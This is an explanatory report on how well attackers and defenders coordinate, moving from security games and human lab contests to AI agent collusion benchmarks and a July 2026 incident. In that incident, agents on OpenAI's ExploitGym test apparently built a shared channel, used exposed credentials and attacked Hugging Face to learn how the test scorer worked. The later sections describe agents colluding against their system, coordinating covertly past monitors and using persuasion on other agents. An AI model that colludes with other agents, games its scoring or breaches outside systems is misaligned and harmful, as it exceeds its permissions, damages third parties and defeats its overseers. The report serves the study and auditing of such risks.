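A ratio of 1.434 means a loss of about 30 percent, and 3.347 a loss of about 70 percent. The second row is deliberately close to the worst case described above, so it may not be typical. The losses were greatest for patrols of medium length, because the boats' routes hardly overlapped on short patrols and the two boats could cover nearly everything on long ones. Jiang and colleagues consider the model in which agencies commit in turn more realistic, but suggest that even this may be optimistic because it still assumes that all the agencies want the same thing.

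### Agencies with different priorities

Gan, Elkind and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games*, dropped that assumption. In their model, agencies pool their guards and a mechanism, meaning a fixed rule, turns their stated priorities into a joint patrol. They wanted it to have four properties:

- Efficiency: no other patrol would make one agency better off without making another worse off.
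- A guarantee: no agency does worse than it would have done without coordination.
- Honesty: no agency gains by misreporting its priorities.
- Stability: no agency gains by ignoring the patrol it is asked to carry out.

No mechanism has all four. Every agency wants every target to be safe, but if an attack must happen, each would prefer it to be on a target that matters less to them. An agency can therefore gain by leaving such a target slightly less protected than the others, to draw the attacker there.

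Suppose two agencies each guard their own town, and the attacker finds both towns equally attractive. The attacker targets town A in one equilibrium and town B in the other, and each agency prefers the equilibrium where the attacker goes to the other's town. No mechanism can give both agencies their preferred equilibrium, so Gan and colleagues guarantee only that each agency does at least as well as in its worst equilibrium.

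With three or more targets, no honest mechanism can provide this weaker guarantee. The proof uses a theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite, who showed that if there are at least three candidates and any of them can win, the only voting rule that never rewards a dishonest vote is a dictatorship. Gan and colleagues show that an honest mechanism with the guarantee would amount to such a voting rule, with the targets as candidates. One agency would then decide where the attack goes, and could send it to the target that a second agency most wants to protect. The second agency would have been better off alone, which contradicts the guarantee.

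Efficiency, the guarantee and stability can't always all hold, even if everyone's priorities are known. Gan and colleagues showed this using an example with three agencies, each with one guard, and five targets. An efficient patrol in this example makes all five targets equally attractive to the attacker, so an agency asked to guard a target where it would like the attack to happen can skip its shift and draw the attacker there. Only one agency is willing to guard either of two particular targets, but they need a combined coverage of about 1.35 and it has only one guard.

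If a central authority controls the guards and knows the agencies' true priorities, Gan and colleagues' method quickly finds a patrol that is efficient and meets the weaker guarantee. In a special case, where among other things the authority already knows the equilibrium the agencies would otherwise be in, a variant also gives the agencies no reason to misreport their priorities. But independent agencies may have no such authority, so an auditor would need to see the agreement that puts somebody in charge of the guards.

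### Poachers who can share their takings

Conflicting interests can weaken attackers too, and a defender may try to exploit this. In *A Game Theoretic Approach on Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries*, Gholami, Wilder and colleagues (2016) studied a collusive security game with one defender and two attackers, each with their own targets. The attackers can work alone or agree to split their takings equally. If they agree, every successful attack also earns a bonus, which represents the benefits of cooperation, such as shared transport or information.

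The defender can try to split the pair by guarding one side more heavily. The attacker on that side then wants to share, while the other may prefer to keep everything. Suppose the attackers expect to earn a and b if they act alone, where a is larger, and the bonus is ε. Sharing gives each of them at most (a + b)/2 + ε, so the attacker who expects a refuses whenever a − b is greater than 2ε, and often at a smaller gap. For two park layouts with a bonus of 1, the model predicted that collusion would stop abruptly at gaps of 0.9 and 0.8, and that the defender's losses would be lowest at a gap of 1.5.

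The researchers tested this with an online game in which people played poachers in an African wildlife park. Each player first decided whether to collude with a fellow poacher in the other half of the park, then chose one of nine squares in their own half. The reward depended on the number of hippos in the square, and the penalty for getting caught was 1. *Predicting and Planning against Real-world Adversaries* (Gholami, 2019) reports the full experiment, which had 700 participants, with about 50 in each set-up. Participants earned $0.50 plus a bonus of between $0.04 and $1.32 that depended on their results.

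As the gap widened from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, the better-placed players became less willing to collude, but gradually rather than abruptly. The worse-placed players were keen to collude at every gap. Some better-placed players refused when colluding would have paid, and a considerable number agreed when it cost them money. Gholami and colleagues fitted a model to the players' choices and used it to design new patrols. In both layouts, these led to lower average losses than all four of the original patrols, and six of the eight differences were statistically significant. Reducing collusion did not always help the defender. In one layout, losses were lower at a gap of 2 than at a gap of 3, although more players colluded at 2.

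*Imbalanced Collusive Security Games* (Ou, Tambe and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with 1,800 participants, gave a more modest view of what patrols can achieve. In the better-performing model, patrols aimed to split the attackers only when their potential rewards differed to begin with. When the rewards were the same, the model treated collusion as likely and used patrols to limit the damage.

For an auditor, the players who colluded at a loss matter most. The prediction that they would refuse relied on an obstacle to coordination that seemed real in theory, and a defender who trusted it would have underestimated the attackers. However, the experiments measure only willingness to collude. The fellow poacher was a computer program that players were led to believe was a person, so no two people ever had to coordinate, unlike in laboratory contests where groups attack and defend for money.

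### When planning for organised thieves backfires

In the poaching game, the defender loses whatever the attackers gain, but real attackers often have other aims. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) notes that attackers with economic motives may collude differently from those with political ones, while existing studies assume that any group of attackers can collude. Assuming that profit-seeking attackers coordinate perfectly can make a defender less safe.

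Suppose one guard protects two gates. The first leads to a vault that two thieves must work together to open. They would take goods worth 10, and the owner would lose the same amount. The second leads to a control room, where a single thief could strip out copper worth 1, but the damage would cost the owner 100. The guard can stop any attack at the gate where they are standing.

A cautious planner assumes the two thieves coordinate perfectly and want as much money as possible. If the guard is at the vault nine days in ten, the thieves can expect 10 × 0.1 = 1 from the vault and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 from the control room. They choose the vault, and the owner's expected loss is only 1. This is close to the best the owner can do against such a pair, since guarding the vault much more often would send them to the control room.

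Now suppose the thieves never manage to team up. Neither can open the vault alone, so a lone thief goes for the copper. The control room is unguarded nine days in ten, so the owner's expected loss is 100 × 0.9 = 90, which is ninety times the loss when the thieves can team up.

This is consistent with the argument that perfect coordination gives an upper bound on attackers' power. The organised thieves could also have attacked the control room, but they preferred another option. The bound covers only what attackers can do, and the planner combined it with a guess about what they would want to do. This distinction doesn't matter when the two sides' interests are strictly opposed, because losing an option can never lead an attacker to do more damage. If their interests are not strictly opposed, an attacker who loses an option may switch to one that is worse for the defender.

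Steering attackers in this way is normal in security games where the two sides have separate payoffs. In the example where the price of miscoordination has no upper limit, the guards protect the middle target so that the attacker will go elsewhere. Such a plan can fail if the defender is wrong about what the attacker wants or can do.

The owner can avoid the problem by planning for an attacker who maximises damage instead of profit. The guard should then be at the vault one day in eleven and at the control room the other ten, which makes the expected loss the same at both gates.

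| Guard's schedule | Loss if the thieves team up | Loss if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| At the vault 9 days in 10 | 1 | 90 |
| At the vault 1 day in 11 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

With the second schedule, the expected loss can't exceed 9.1, whatever the thieves want and however well they coordinate. But the owner gives up the chance of losing only 1 to a well-coordinated pair of thieves who want only money.

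## Laboratory contests between attacking and defending groups

The poaching experiments measured how willing people were to collude, but willing partners can still fail to act together. De Dreu, Gross and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*. They ran 46 sessions in which three attackers tried to take money from three defenders. The 276 participants had a median age of about 21.

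In every round, each person receives 20 units and decides alone how many to put into their group's pool. Nobody gets these contributions back. If the attackers' pool is larger than the defenders', the attackers share equally whatever the defenders kept, and the defenders end the round with nothing. Otherwise, all six people keep what they didn't contribute. The players sit in separate cubicles and learn both groups' totals after each round. The instructions call the groups A and B and don't mention attack or defence.

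### One round in numbers

Suppose each of three defenders contributes 7 units, which makes a pool of 21 and leaves 39 for the attackers to take. Two attackers contribute 10 and 8. If the third contributes 6, the attackers have 24 and win, and each receives 13 of the 39 units. If the third contributes nothing, they have 18 and lose.

| Player | Contribution | Earnings if the third attacker contributes 6 | Earnings if the third attacker contributes 0 |
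|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker | 10 | 23 | 10 |
| Second attacker | 8 | 25 | 12 |
| Third attacker | 6 or 0 | 27 | 20 |
| Each defender | 7 | 0 | 13 |

The third attacker earns more than the other two in both cases, so every attacker has a reason to leave the cost to the others. Each also has to guess what the others will do. Here 4 units from the third attacker would have been enough to win, but 3 would have produced a tie and wasted the whole attack.

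Defenders have less reason than attackers to withhold contributions. De Dreu and Gross (2019), in *Revisiting the form and function of conflict*, explain that attackers keep whatever they didn't contribute even when the attack fails. A defender who contributes nothing loses all 20 units if the defence fails.

Attackers also need to agree on timing. Suppose the defenders contribute 21 units in each of two rounds. Attackers who contribute 12 units in each round lose both times. If they instead contribute all 24 in one round and nothing in the other, they take 39 units. But to do this, three attackers who can't talk to each other would all have to pick the same round.

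In principle, the attackers can always leave the defenders with nothing by contributing all 60 of their units. The defenders then either lose whatever they kept or match the 60 and have nothing left. An effectivity table would therefore list "the defenders end with nothing" as an outcome the attackers can force. But forcing it would seldom be worthwhile. Against a defending pool of 21 units, for example, each attacker would finish with 13 units, fewer than the 20 they started with.

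Under these basic rules, the real attackers won only 22.5 percent of rounds. They contributed less than the defenders, their contributions varied more within each group, and more of them contributed nothing.

De Dreu and colleagues compared this with a Nash equilibrium in which every player randomises, where they calculated that attackers should win 32.45 percent of rounds. This figure is doubtful, because if three players on each side drew independently from the paper's own equilibrium probabilities, the attackers would win about 46 percent. The researchers also treated each group as a single player, which amounts to assuming perfect coordination on both sides, and got 37.5 percent. The attackers fell short of all three figures, but the size of the shortfall depends on which one is right. Comparisons between procedures are more informative, because they don't need a theoretical benchmark.

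### Separating motivation from coordination

Attackers might do badly because they don't want to contribute or because they can't coordinate their contributions. De Dreu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by changing the rules for five of the ten rounds in each session.

In 24 sessions, members could punish others in their own group. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 unit and the target 3. If attackers had been losing for lack of motivation, punishment should have helped them win. It raised their contributions, and the share of attackers who contributed nothing fell from 23 to 13 percent, but they didn't win noticeably more often. Their overall success rate in these sessions was 23.75 percent.

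In the other 22 sessions, the members of each group decided one after another in a random order and could see what their teammates had already contributed. The attackers' average contribution didn't change detectably, but their contributions became more alike. Their success rate rose from 20 to 35 percent, or about 16 more victories in 110 rounds. Deciding in turn did little to improve the defenders' coordination, which was already good.

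De Dreu and colleagues concluded that attackers lose mainly because they coordinate badly. The experiments support this but don't quite settle it. With so few sessions, the researchers could have missed a modest effect of punishment on success. Moving in turn also reduced the share of attackers who contributed nothing, from 31 to 23 percent, so seeing a teammate contribute may have made attackers more willing to contribute as well as better informed.

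The measure of coordination is also imperfect because it records how similar the members' contributions are, while an attack's strength depends only on their total. Contributions of 20, 4 and 0 make as strong an attack as 8, 8 and 8. Groups that scored higher on this measure won more often, but the correlation was only 0.30.

### Attackers who are the disorganised side

In this contest, the attackers coordinated worse than the defenders, so defenders are not always worse at coordinating. Whichever side is better organised, auditors still have reason to treat the two differently, because overrating defenders is more dangerous than overrating attackers, even if most defenders coordinate well.

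The contest also shows that it is risky to count on attackers being disorganised. An auditor who watched only the ordinary rounds of the second experiment might have concluded that attackers succeed one time in five. When attackers could see one another's choices, they succeeded more than one time in three, close to the 37.5 percent predicted for perfectly coordinated groups, even though they still couldn't talk or agree on a plan in advance. De Dreu and Gross cite another experiment in which attackers also coordinated better and won more often when they moved in turn.

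A later study of the contest, *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans* (De Dreu, Gross and Reddmann, 2022), found that attackers could do far better. In 35 sessions with 210 people, attackers won 39.2 percent of rounds under the ordinary rules, so the low success rate of 2016 didn't fully replicate. They won 75.8 percent of the rounds in which they faced a 40 percent risk of losing whatever they hadn't contributed. In those rounds, their average contribution rose from 7.8 to 11.0 units, fewer attackers contributed nothing, and their contributions became more alike.

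The prediction for perfectly coordinated groups under this risk was only 53.15 percent. Perfect coordination still gives an upper bound on attackers' power, since the attackers could have ruined the defenders in every round. But the prediction also assumed that players care only about their expected earnings, and the attackers spent so much on fighting that they ended up poorer than under the ordinary rules. As with the thieves at the vault, the prediction was wrong about what the attackers would want.

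Oxytocin may also affect how well attackers coordinate. *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans* tested the hormone in the same contest with 480 men, half of whom received it as a nasal spray, and found that it made attacks more coordinated. *Political games of attack and defence* reports that attackers usually win about 30 percent of such contests. An auditor who relied on this average would have badly misjudged the attackers whose savings were at risk.

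### Objections from outside the laboratory

De Dreu and colleagues argued that attackers do similarly badly outside the laboratory. In their historical data, the attacking side succeeded in about 28 percent of disputes between states and 40 percent of hostile company takeovers. Predators that hunt in groups caught their prey about a third of the time. The figure for states is the midpoint of a range from 18 to 38 percent, because 260 disputes had unclear outcomes. Most of the failures were stalemates rather than victories for the defenders. These records can't establish that poor coordination was the reason, since attackers may fail because they are weak or chose a difficult target.

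When De Dreu and Gross set out the wider theory in 2019, the journal published critical commentaries with it. In one, the anthropologists Buckner and Glowacki objected that attackers choose when and where to fight. In small-scale societies they usually ambush their victims, who may flee instead of organising a defence. Buckner and Glowacki cite records of 238 deadly incidents in lowland South America, and an attacker died in only five of them. These records leave out raids in which nobody died, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate, but they suggest that surprise makes attacking much safer. The laboratory contest has no surprise attacks, because both sides know when a round begins and choose at the same time. Human supervisors of a computer system, however, may not know that an attack has started.

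Fog, another commentator, pointed out that defenders can also leave the fighting to others. Each defender has a reason to do so if defending costs them more than their own share of the loss it prevents. Which side has the harder problem therefore depends on the particular costs and gains. Hüffmeier and Mazei cited older experiments in which groups could compete, cooperate or withdraw to safety. In single encounters, groups competed at least as often as they withdrew, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that groups need special help to organise an attack.

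Rusch and Böhm questioned the division into attackers and defenders. In long conflicts, each side attacks at some times and defends at others, and both may believe they are defending themselves. This objection doesn't affect an auditor's labels, which depend only on the harm in question. But if people coordinate better when they feel threatened, attackers who think they are protecting something may coordinate as well as defenders do. De Dreu and Gross describe how leaders use propaganda to present an attack as self-defence.

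### Defences that are only as strong as their weakest member

Because the contest adds contributions together, a defender who contributes a lot can make up for one who contributes little. Many real defences don't allow this. Suppose three defenders contribute 10, 8 and 3 units. If they pool these, the 21 units stop any attack of up to 21. If each defender guards a separate entrance, an attacker who uses 4 units at the entrance defended by 3 gets in.

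When defenders must hold every entrance and attackers need only one success, economists say the defenders face a weakest-link task and the attackers a best-shot task. In his commentary on De Dreu and Gross, Chowdhury described attack and defence between groups this way and noted that nobody had yet tested such group contests experimentally.

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an older experiment on the weakest-link task without an attacker. Each group member chose a level of effort from 1 to 7 and earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest level chosen in the group, minus $0.10 times their own level. Each member earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a member who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

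Nobody gains by free-riding here, because when everyone else chooses 7, the best choice is also 7. Even so, in groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. Most pairs that stayed together reached 7.

A simple calculation shows why group size matters so much. Suppose a player thinks each of the others will choose 7 with probability 0.95 and 1 otherwise. With one partner, choosing 7 earns $1.24 on average, compared with the $0.70 guaranteed by choosing 1. In a group of 16, the chance that all fifteen others choose 7 is only 46 percent (0.95^15), so choosing 7 earns an average of about $0.66 and choosing 1 is better. People can therefore give up on a joint effort that everyone wants, even when each is nearly certain that any given member will cooperate.

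Defence is a weakest-link task when one lapse is enough to let the attacker in. Examples include installing a security update on every server, keeping secret a password that a whole department knows, and checking every route by which data could leave a company. A shutdown is also a weakest-link task if everybody must approve it, but it is a best-shot task if any one supervisor can trigger it.

The success of three defenders with a common pool is therefore poor evidence of how thirty people would do if each had to guard something different. An auditor needs to know both how willing the members are to contribute and how their efforts combine.

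### From student groups to AI agents

Much of the attackers' trouble in the laboratory came from conditions that AI agents may not face. The players had private money to protect, which tempted them to free-ride. Agents working towards the same goal may have no such private stake, unless their training or instructions reward them separately. The players also couldn't talk to each other. *Offensive unpredictability and defensive tracking in intergroup conflict show sex-differentiated patterns* describes a later version of the contest, in which people had 12 seconds to decide and still couldn't talk. AI agents can often exchange messages or read the same files, and copies of one model may tend to make the same choice even without communicating.

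AI agents may still coordinate imperfectly because they misunderstand one another or lose track of a long plan. The COLOSSEUM experiments measure such coordination directly. But the 22.5 percent success rate of three silent students is not an upper limit on what a group of agents could do.

Human supervisors have more in common with the students, but they may not do as well as the laboratory defenders. A defender who saved money by contributing nothing lost it all if the attackers won. An employee who skips a tedious safety check usually keeps the time saved, while the company or the public bears most of the loss if something goes wrong. In that respect, the employee's incentives are closer to those of the laboratory attackers, who kept whatever they held back even when their group failed.

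## COLOSSEUM: measuring how well colluding AI agents coordinate

The students in these contests sat in silence, so the researchers had to infer each student's intentions from their contributions. AI agents usually coordinate in writing, so an auditor can read their plan and check how much of it they carried out.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests built around this comparison. In each test, a team of language-model agents shares a job, such as dividing up software tickets, scheduling meetings or moving patients through hospitals. The agents exchange messages for several rounds, and then each one acts. Because the researchers set the scoring rules, they can work out the best joint outcome and measure how far the team fell short of it. In some runs, they also give two agents a private channel and look for collusion, in which some members of a system coordinate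 against the purpose of the whole.

### Four agents and four tickets

The measures are based on regret, the gap between the reward an agent or team could have had and the reward it got.

- Overall regret is the team's reward under the best joint outcome, minus the reward it actually earned.
- One agent's regret is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it earned.
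- Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition, minus the average regret of those inside it. A positive number means that the coalition missed out on less than everyone else did.

Suppose agents A, B, C and D each claim one of four tickets, worth 10, 8, 6 and 4 points. If two agents claim the same ticket, neither earns anything. The team can earn at most 28 points, by claiming all four tickets. A and B have the private channel.

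If A and B take the two best tickets and trick C and D into both claiming the third, the team earns 18 points and its overall regret is 10. A and B could not have gained by switching. C and D earned nothing, and either could have earned 4 points by taking the unclaimed ticket, so the coalition advantage is 4 − 0 = 4.

| What the agents claim | Team's reward | Overall regret | Average regret of A and B | Average regret of C and D | Coalition advantage |
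|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10, B 8, C 6, D 4 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A 10, B 8, C and D both 6 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B both 10, C 8, D 6 | 14 | 14 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

A and B also earn more than the others in the first row, but their advantage is 0 because nobody could have done better by switching alone. In the last row, A and B collude so badly that they hurt themselves as well as the team. COLOSSEUM's own ticket task is more complicated. Each agent has private skills and limited working hours, so a ticket that is easy for one agent may be hard for another.

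To calculate coalition advantage, an auditor has to know who is in the coalition. The researchers knew because they had chosen the pair. A real system with six agents has 56 possible coalitions of two to five members, and an auditor who tried them all would probably find several that seemed to have an advantage just by chance.

Nakamura and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4, rate the agents' messages for collusion, from 0 (no evidence) to 5 (central to the discussion).

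### What 19 models did with a private channel

The main experiment compared three set-ups for each of 19 models. In the control, all agents used one public channel. In the second set-up, a randomly chosen pair also had a private channel, with no instruction or hint to collude. In the third, the pair had the private channel and were told to maximise their joint reward.

| Set-up | Models whose pair gained an advantage over the control | Models whose talk score rose by at least 1 point |
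|---|---|---|
| Private channel, no instruction | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Private channel and instruction | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The pair would come out ahead in about half of the models even if the private channel made no difference. By chance alone, it would do so in 11 or more of 19 models about one time in three, and in 15 or more about one time in a hundred. So the top row is weaker evidence than it seems that the agents are colluding covertly, helping each other without saying anything suspicious.

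A paired test in the paper's appendix gives a similar result. Without an instruction, the private channel raised the average talk score by 0.51, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71, so it had a small but reliable effect on what the agents said. The average gain in coalition advantage was 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may well have had no effect on what the agents achieved.

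Even the change in talk may be partly innocent. On the scoring scale, 1 means very weak hints and 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one private message, an agent in an uninstructed pair suggested that the two avoid duplicating each other's work, which the whole team was supposed to do. The channel also gave the pair more room to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy.

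Some models may still collude in their actions without any instruction. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini on 50 random versions of the task instead of 10, the private channel raised the pair's advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They chose this model because it had already shown a large gain, so they treat the result as exploratory.

Results for instructed colluders also vary between studies. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reused the ticket task with four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three ways of connecting the agents. The coalition earned reliably less than the honest agents in ten of the twelve combinations and reliably more in none. However, Hagag and colleagues defined advantage as the difference in average reward, which gives A and B an advantage of 4 in the first row of the example above, where nobody has done anything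 wrong. The two sets of numbers therefore aren't comparable, and Hagag and colleagues draw no conclusions about collusion from this task. An auditor might have judged colluding agents harmless from these results alone, or harmful from the 15 of 19 alone.

### Collusion on paper

Nakamura and colleagues often saw what they call "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude but then choose actions that don't serve the plan. This could happen because the agents coordinate badly, the actions they need aren't available, or a safeguard stops them.

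Agents claim tickets in a random order, so honest agents might have taken the best ones before the colluders had a turn. To test this, the researchers let the colluders go first in runs with the model Kimi-K2. The pair still gained no significant advantage, even though better tickets were available. In the terms of the effectivity table, the colluders had a winning joint strategy and a private channel to agree on it, but they didn't play it.

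Agents' messages are therefore a poor guide to what they will achieve. Across the 19 models, the rise in talk score correlated slightly negatively with the gain in advantage (−0.14 with the instruction and −0.24 without it), though neither correlation differs significantly from zero. An auditor who read only the messages might flag pairs that achieve nothing and miss pairs that succeed with little sign of it in their messages.

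How well the agents coordinated also depended on small details of the test, such as the wording of the instructions. Kimi-K2 agents gained a larger advantage when they were simply told to maximise the pair's joint reward than when they were encouraged to deceive and manipulate. An auditor who tried only the instructions encouraging deception and manipulation would have underestimated the agents.

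Persuading the other agents usually helped the colluders but sometimes hurt them. When they claimed to be in charge or offered favours in return for cooperation, their own regret rose in the worst cases to 2.65 and 2.77 times its usual level. The colluders had converged on the same attractive ticket, like A and B in the last row of the example. With GPT-4o-mini, claiming authority raised the colluders' average regret from 3.57 to 9.45 in a randomly connected network, but lowered it from 8.17 to 3.09 in a network with one agent at the hub. A defender who counted on the colluders hindering each other would therefore have been depending on which agents could message each other.

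Even that may be too strong a conclusion, since each average comes from five random versions of the task. In the hub network without persuasion, the colluders' regret ranged from 0 to 20. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of AI coding teams, found that measurements of coordination can vary substantially between runs with the same model and settings, and warned that a single run is only one sample of how a team behaves.

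### The agent that controls the supplies

In the hospital task, most agents run a department, such as surgery or radiology, and schedule its patients. One agent, the provisioner, moves supplies such as anaesthetics between hospitals. Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to benefit themselves without harming the overall result, and others to damage the system even if doing so hurt them too.

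Success depended heavily on whether the coalition included the provisioner. Coalitions that tried to cause damage produced an overall regret of 0.16 to 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they included it. Coalitions of departments alone produced 0.13 to 0.20 with GPT models and 0.07 with Kimi-K2. For coalitions that tried to benefit quietly, their own regret was 0.02 to 0.08 with the provisioner and 0.20 to 0.32 without it.

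This obstacle differs from collusion on paper. The departments' main problem was that they had few useful actions, which an effectivity table already accounts for. Two departments can't move supplies that only the provisioner controls, however well they coordinate. An auditor can rely on such a limit as long as the permissions hold, though the GPT departments still did some damage without the provisioner.

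### Honest teams have the same trouble

Agents that fail to carry out a plan to collude may be reluctant or bad at coordinating. Tests in which the agents have nothing to hide suggest that poor coordination explains at least part of the failure.

*SANZARU* (Li, An and Du, 2026) gave teams of three agents bomb-defusal puzzles. One agent can see the bomb but can't hear, another has the manual but can communicate only in gestures, and the third can cut the wires but can't see. GPT-5.6-Luna solved 90 percent of the puzzles as a single agent with all the information and tools, and 41 percent as a team of three. The gap was especially wide when the team had to time its action. On the simpler puzzles with a light that changed colour every round, the single agent always succeeded and the team succeeded 28 percent of the time.

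Across seven models, the team success rate ranged from 20 percent for Qwen-3.8-Flash to 86 percent for Gemini-3.8-Flash. Li and colleagues traced about 60 percent of the 771 failures to communication. Often the agents failed to agree on what a gesture meant, or one agent told a fact to a teammate who didn't need it. Li and colleagues didn't test the most capable models.

Agents that can write freely to each other also have trouble coordinating. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave pairs of coding agents separate requests that required conflicting changes to the same code. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests satisfied them 62 percent of the time. Two agents working at the same time, unaware of each other, did so 16 percent of the time, and the best message channel raised this only to 32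 percent. Some pairs agreed on a correct design and still failed, for example because each agent left the merging to the other, which is similar to collusion on paper except that these agents were not colluding.

The pairs did far better when the second agent started from the first one's finished code. They succeeded 54 percent of the time, at about the same cost as working in parallel. The attackers in the laboratory contest had also won more often when they moved one after another, so in both cases a simple change of procedure removed much of the difficulty of coordinating.

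Adding agents to a team usually lowers its success rate. In *CooperBench* (2026), another test of coding agents, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four.

### Can an auditor subtract the friction from the threat?

Suppose a theft requires three AI agents with different permissions, and an auditor estimates that a single agent with all the permissions would succeed 90 percent of the time. The bomb-defusal results may not justify lowering that estimate to 41 percent.

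That would be a mistake, because the 41 percent comes from one model under unusually severe restrictions on communication. Three thieves who can all read and write the same files face a different problem. On the same puzzles, the figure was 86 percent with another model, and Qwen-3.8-Flash went from 20 to 60 percent when Li and colleagues let it reason at length before acting.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Collaboration Tax* that the loss also shrinks as models improve. They split each of 32 puzzles between two copies of a model and compared the pair with one copy that saw the whole puzzle. The weakest of the 11 models lost roughly half of their solo success, and more capable models lost steadily less. A few extra sentences of instructions telling the agents to question each other, combine their information and check the answer recovered about 38 percent of the loss. Attackers,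 or whoever instructs them, could make such a change in minutes.

General ability is still an unreliable guide to how well a particular model coordinates. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 did well on individual tasks in a simulated world but much worse on tasks that required coordination. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could leave notes in a shared store, but nobody told them to coordinate. GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated in all 50 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents also coordinated in 50 of 50 runs in a replication, while the higher-tier Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 4 of 50. An auditor who had tested only Sonnet would have greatly underestimated how often Haiku agents coordinate.

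Attackers may be able to coordinate without communicating. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of one model in games where they couldn't communicate. Pairs often beat the equilibrium benchmark, especially when they had to choose the same action, but larger teams were far less reliable.

An auditor also can't tell from a low score whether the agents were unable to collude or disinclined to. Nakamura and colleagues found that, without an instruction to collude, larger models tended to gain less from a private channel than smaller ones did. The larger models could easily have been less inclined to collude, which a different instruction or further training might change. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face outside any benchmark.

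Colluding agents' success in a test gives a lower bound on their power, but their failure doesn't give an upper bound. The table built on perfect coordination remains the safer estimate of the threat unless the defender has a specific reason to think an obstacle will last. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) similarly caution that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not persist.

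An obstacle that the defender creates and maintains is a better candidate for credit in an audit than one that happens to exist. In one experiment, Nakamura and colleagues had a monitor read the private channel and report any collusion on the public one. Over 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4-mini agents told to collude, the coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. This result covers only one model and one task. Whether such a control deserves credit also depends on rules that verification researchers have worked out more carefully.

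For defenders, the auditor should assume that coordination will be as difficult as the tests found. Suppose three AI monitors each see a different part of a system and have to combine what they know to stop an attack. If they run on GPT-5.6-Luna, the 41 percent that the bomb-defusal teams achieve is a much better guide to their performance than the 90 percent that one agent achieves with all the information. Even 41 percent may be too high, because nobody on those teams was trying to mislead the others.

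## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

The colluding pairs in COLOSSEUM often failed to carry out their plans, even though researchers had picked the partners and given them a private channel. In July 2026, a far larger group of AI agents found one another and built a channel themselves. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

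METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest record of how the agents organised themselves. METR is an independent group that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. There was too much text to read in that time, so they left much of the analysis to other AI agents. METR warns that these analysts made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated. The analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

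### From a request for help to 700 attackers

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each received a program with a known weakness and had to break into it through that weakness, then submit a secret string, the flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counts 198 tasks out of 898 that no model has ever solved. They make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. So the agents that looked for another way to pass were mostly those with impossible tasks.

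OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in its own environment. But they all had access to one shared store of software packages, and some noticed that they could leave notes for each other there. The main events, in UTC, were these:

- 8 July, about 23:00. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concludes that its task is impossible and posts a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages.
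- 9 July, morning. A new agent with the same task and a much larger budget takes over PHASEONE10841's notes and starts to organise projects.
- 10 July, about 09:40. An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and posts them on the board.
- 11 July, about 04:40. The same agent gets confidential data out of a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of others drop their projects to join in, and at about 16:00 one of them gets the company's servers to run its commands.
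- 12 July, about 01:30. A large share of the agents stop running at the same moment.
- 13 July, 14:14. The last recorded action takes place, after Hugging Face's security team has cut off network access.

The final time comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction. The start time is less certain, because OpenAI dates the first write to the board to 16:01 on 8 July, seven hours before the first message in METR's account. PHASEONE10841 discovered it could write to the store about seven hours before it asked for help, so OpenAI may have counted a test entry as a message. Other agents had also started a separate, less popular board by 17:00.

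The agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to find records there that showed how the ExploitGym scorer worked. METR's AI analysts looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged every motive they found. They tagged 97 agents as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour. METR didn't check these tags closely, but the gap is wide. Most agents seem to have joined without being recruited, because the project suited their own aims.

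### How the group held together

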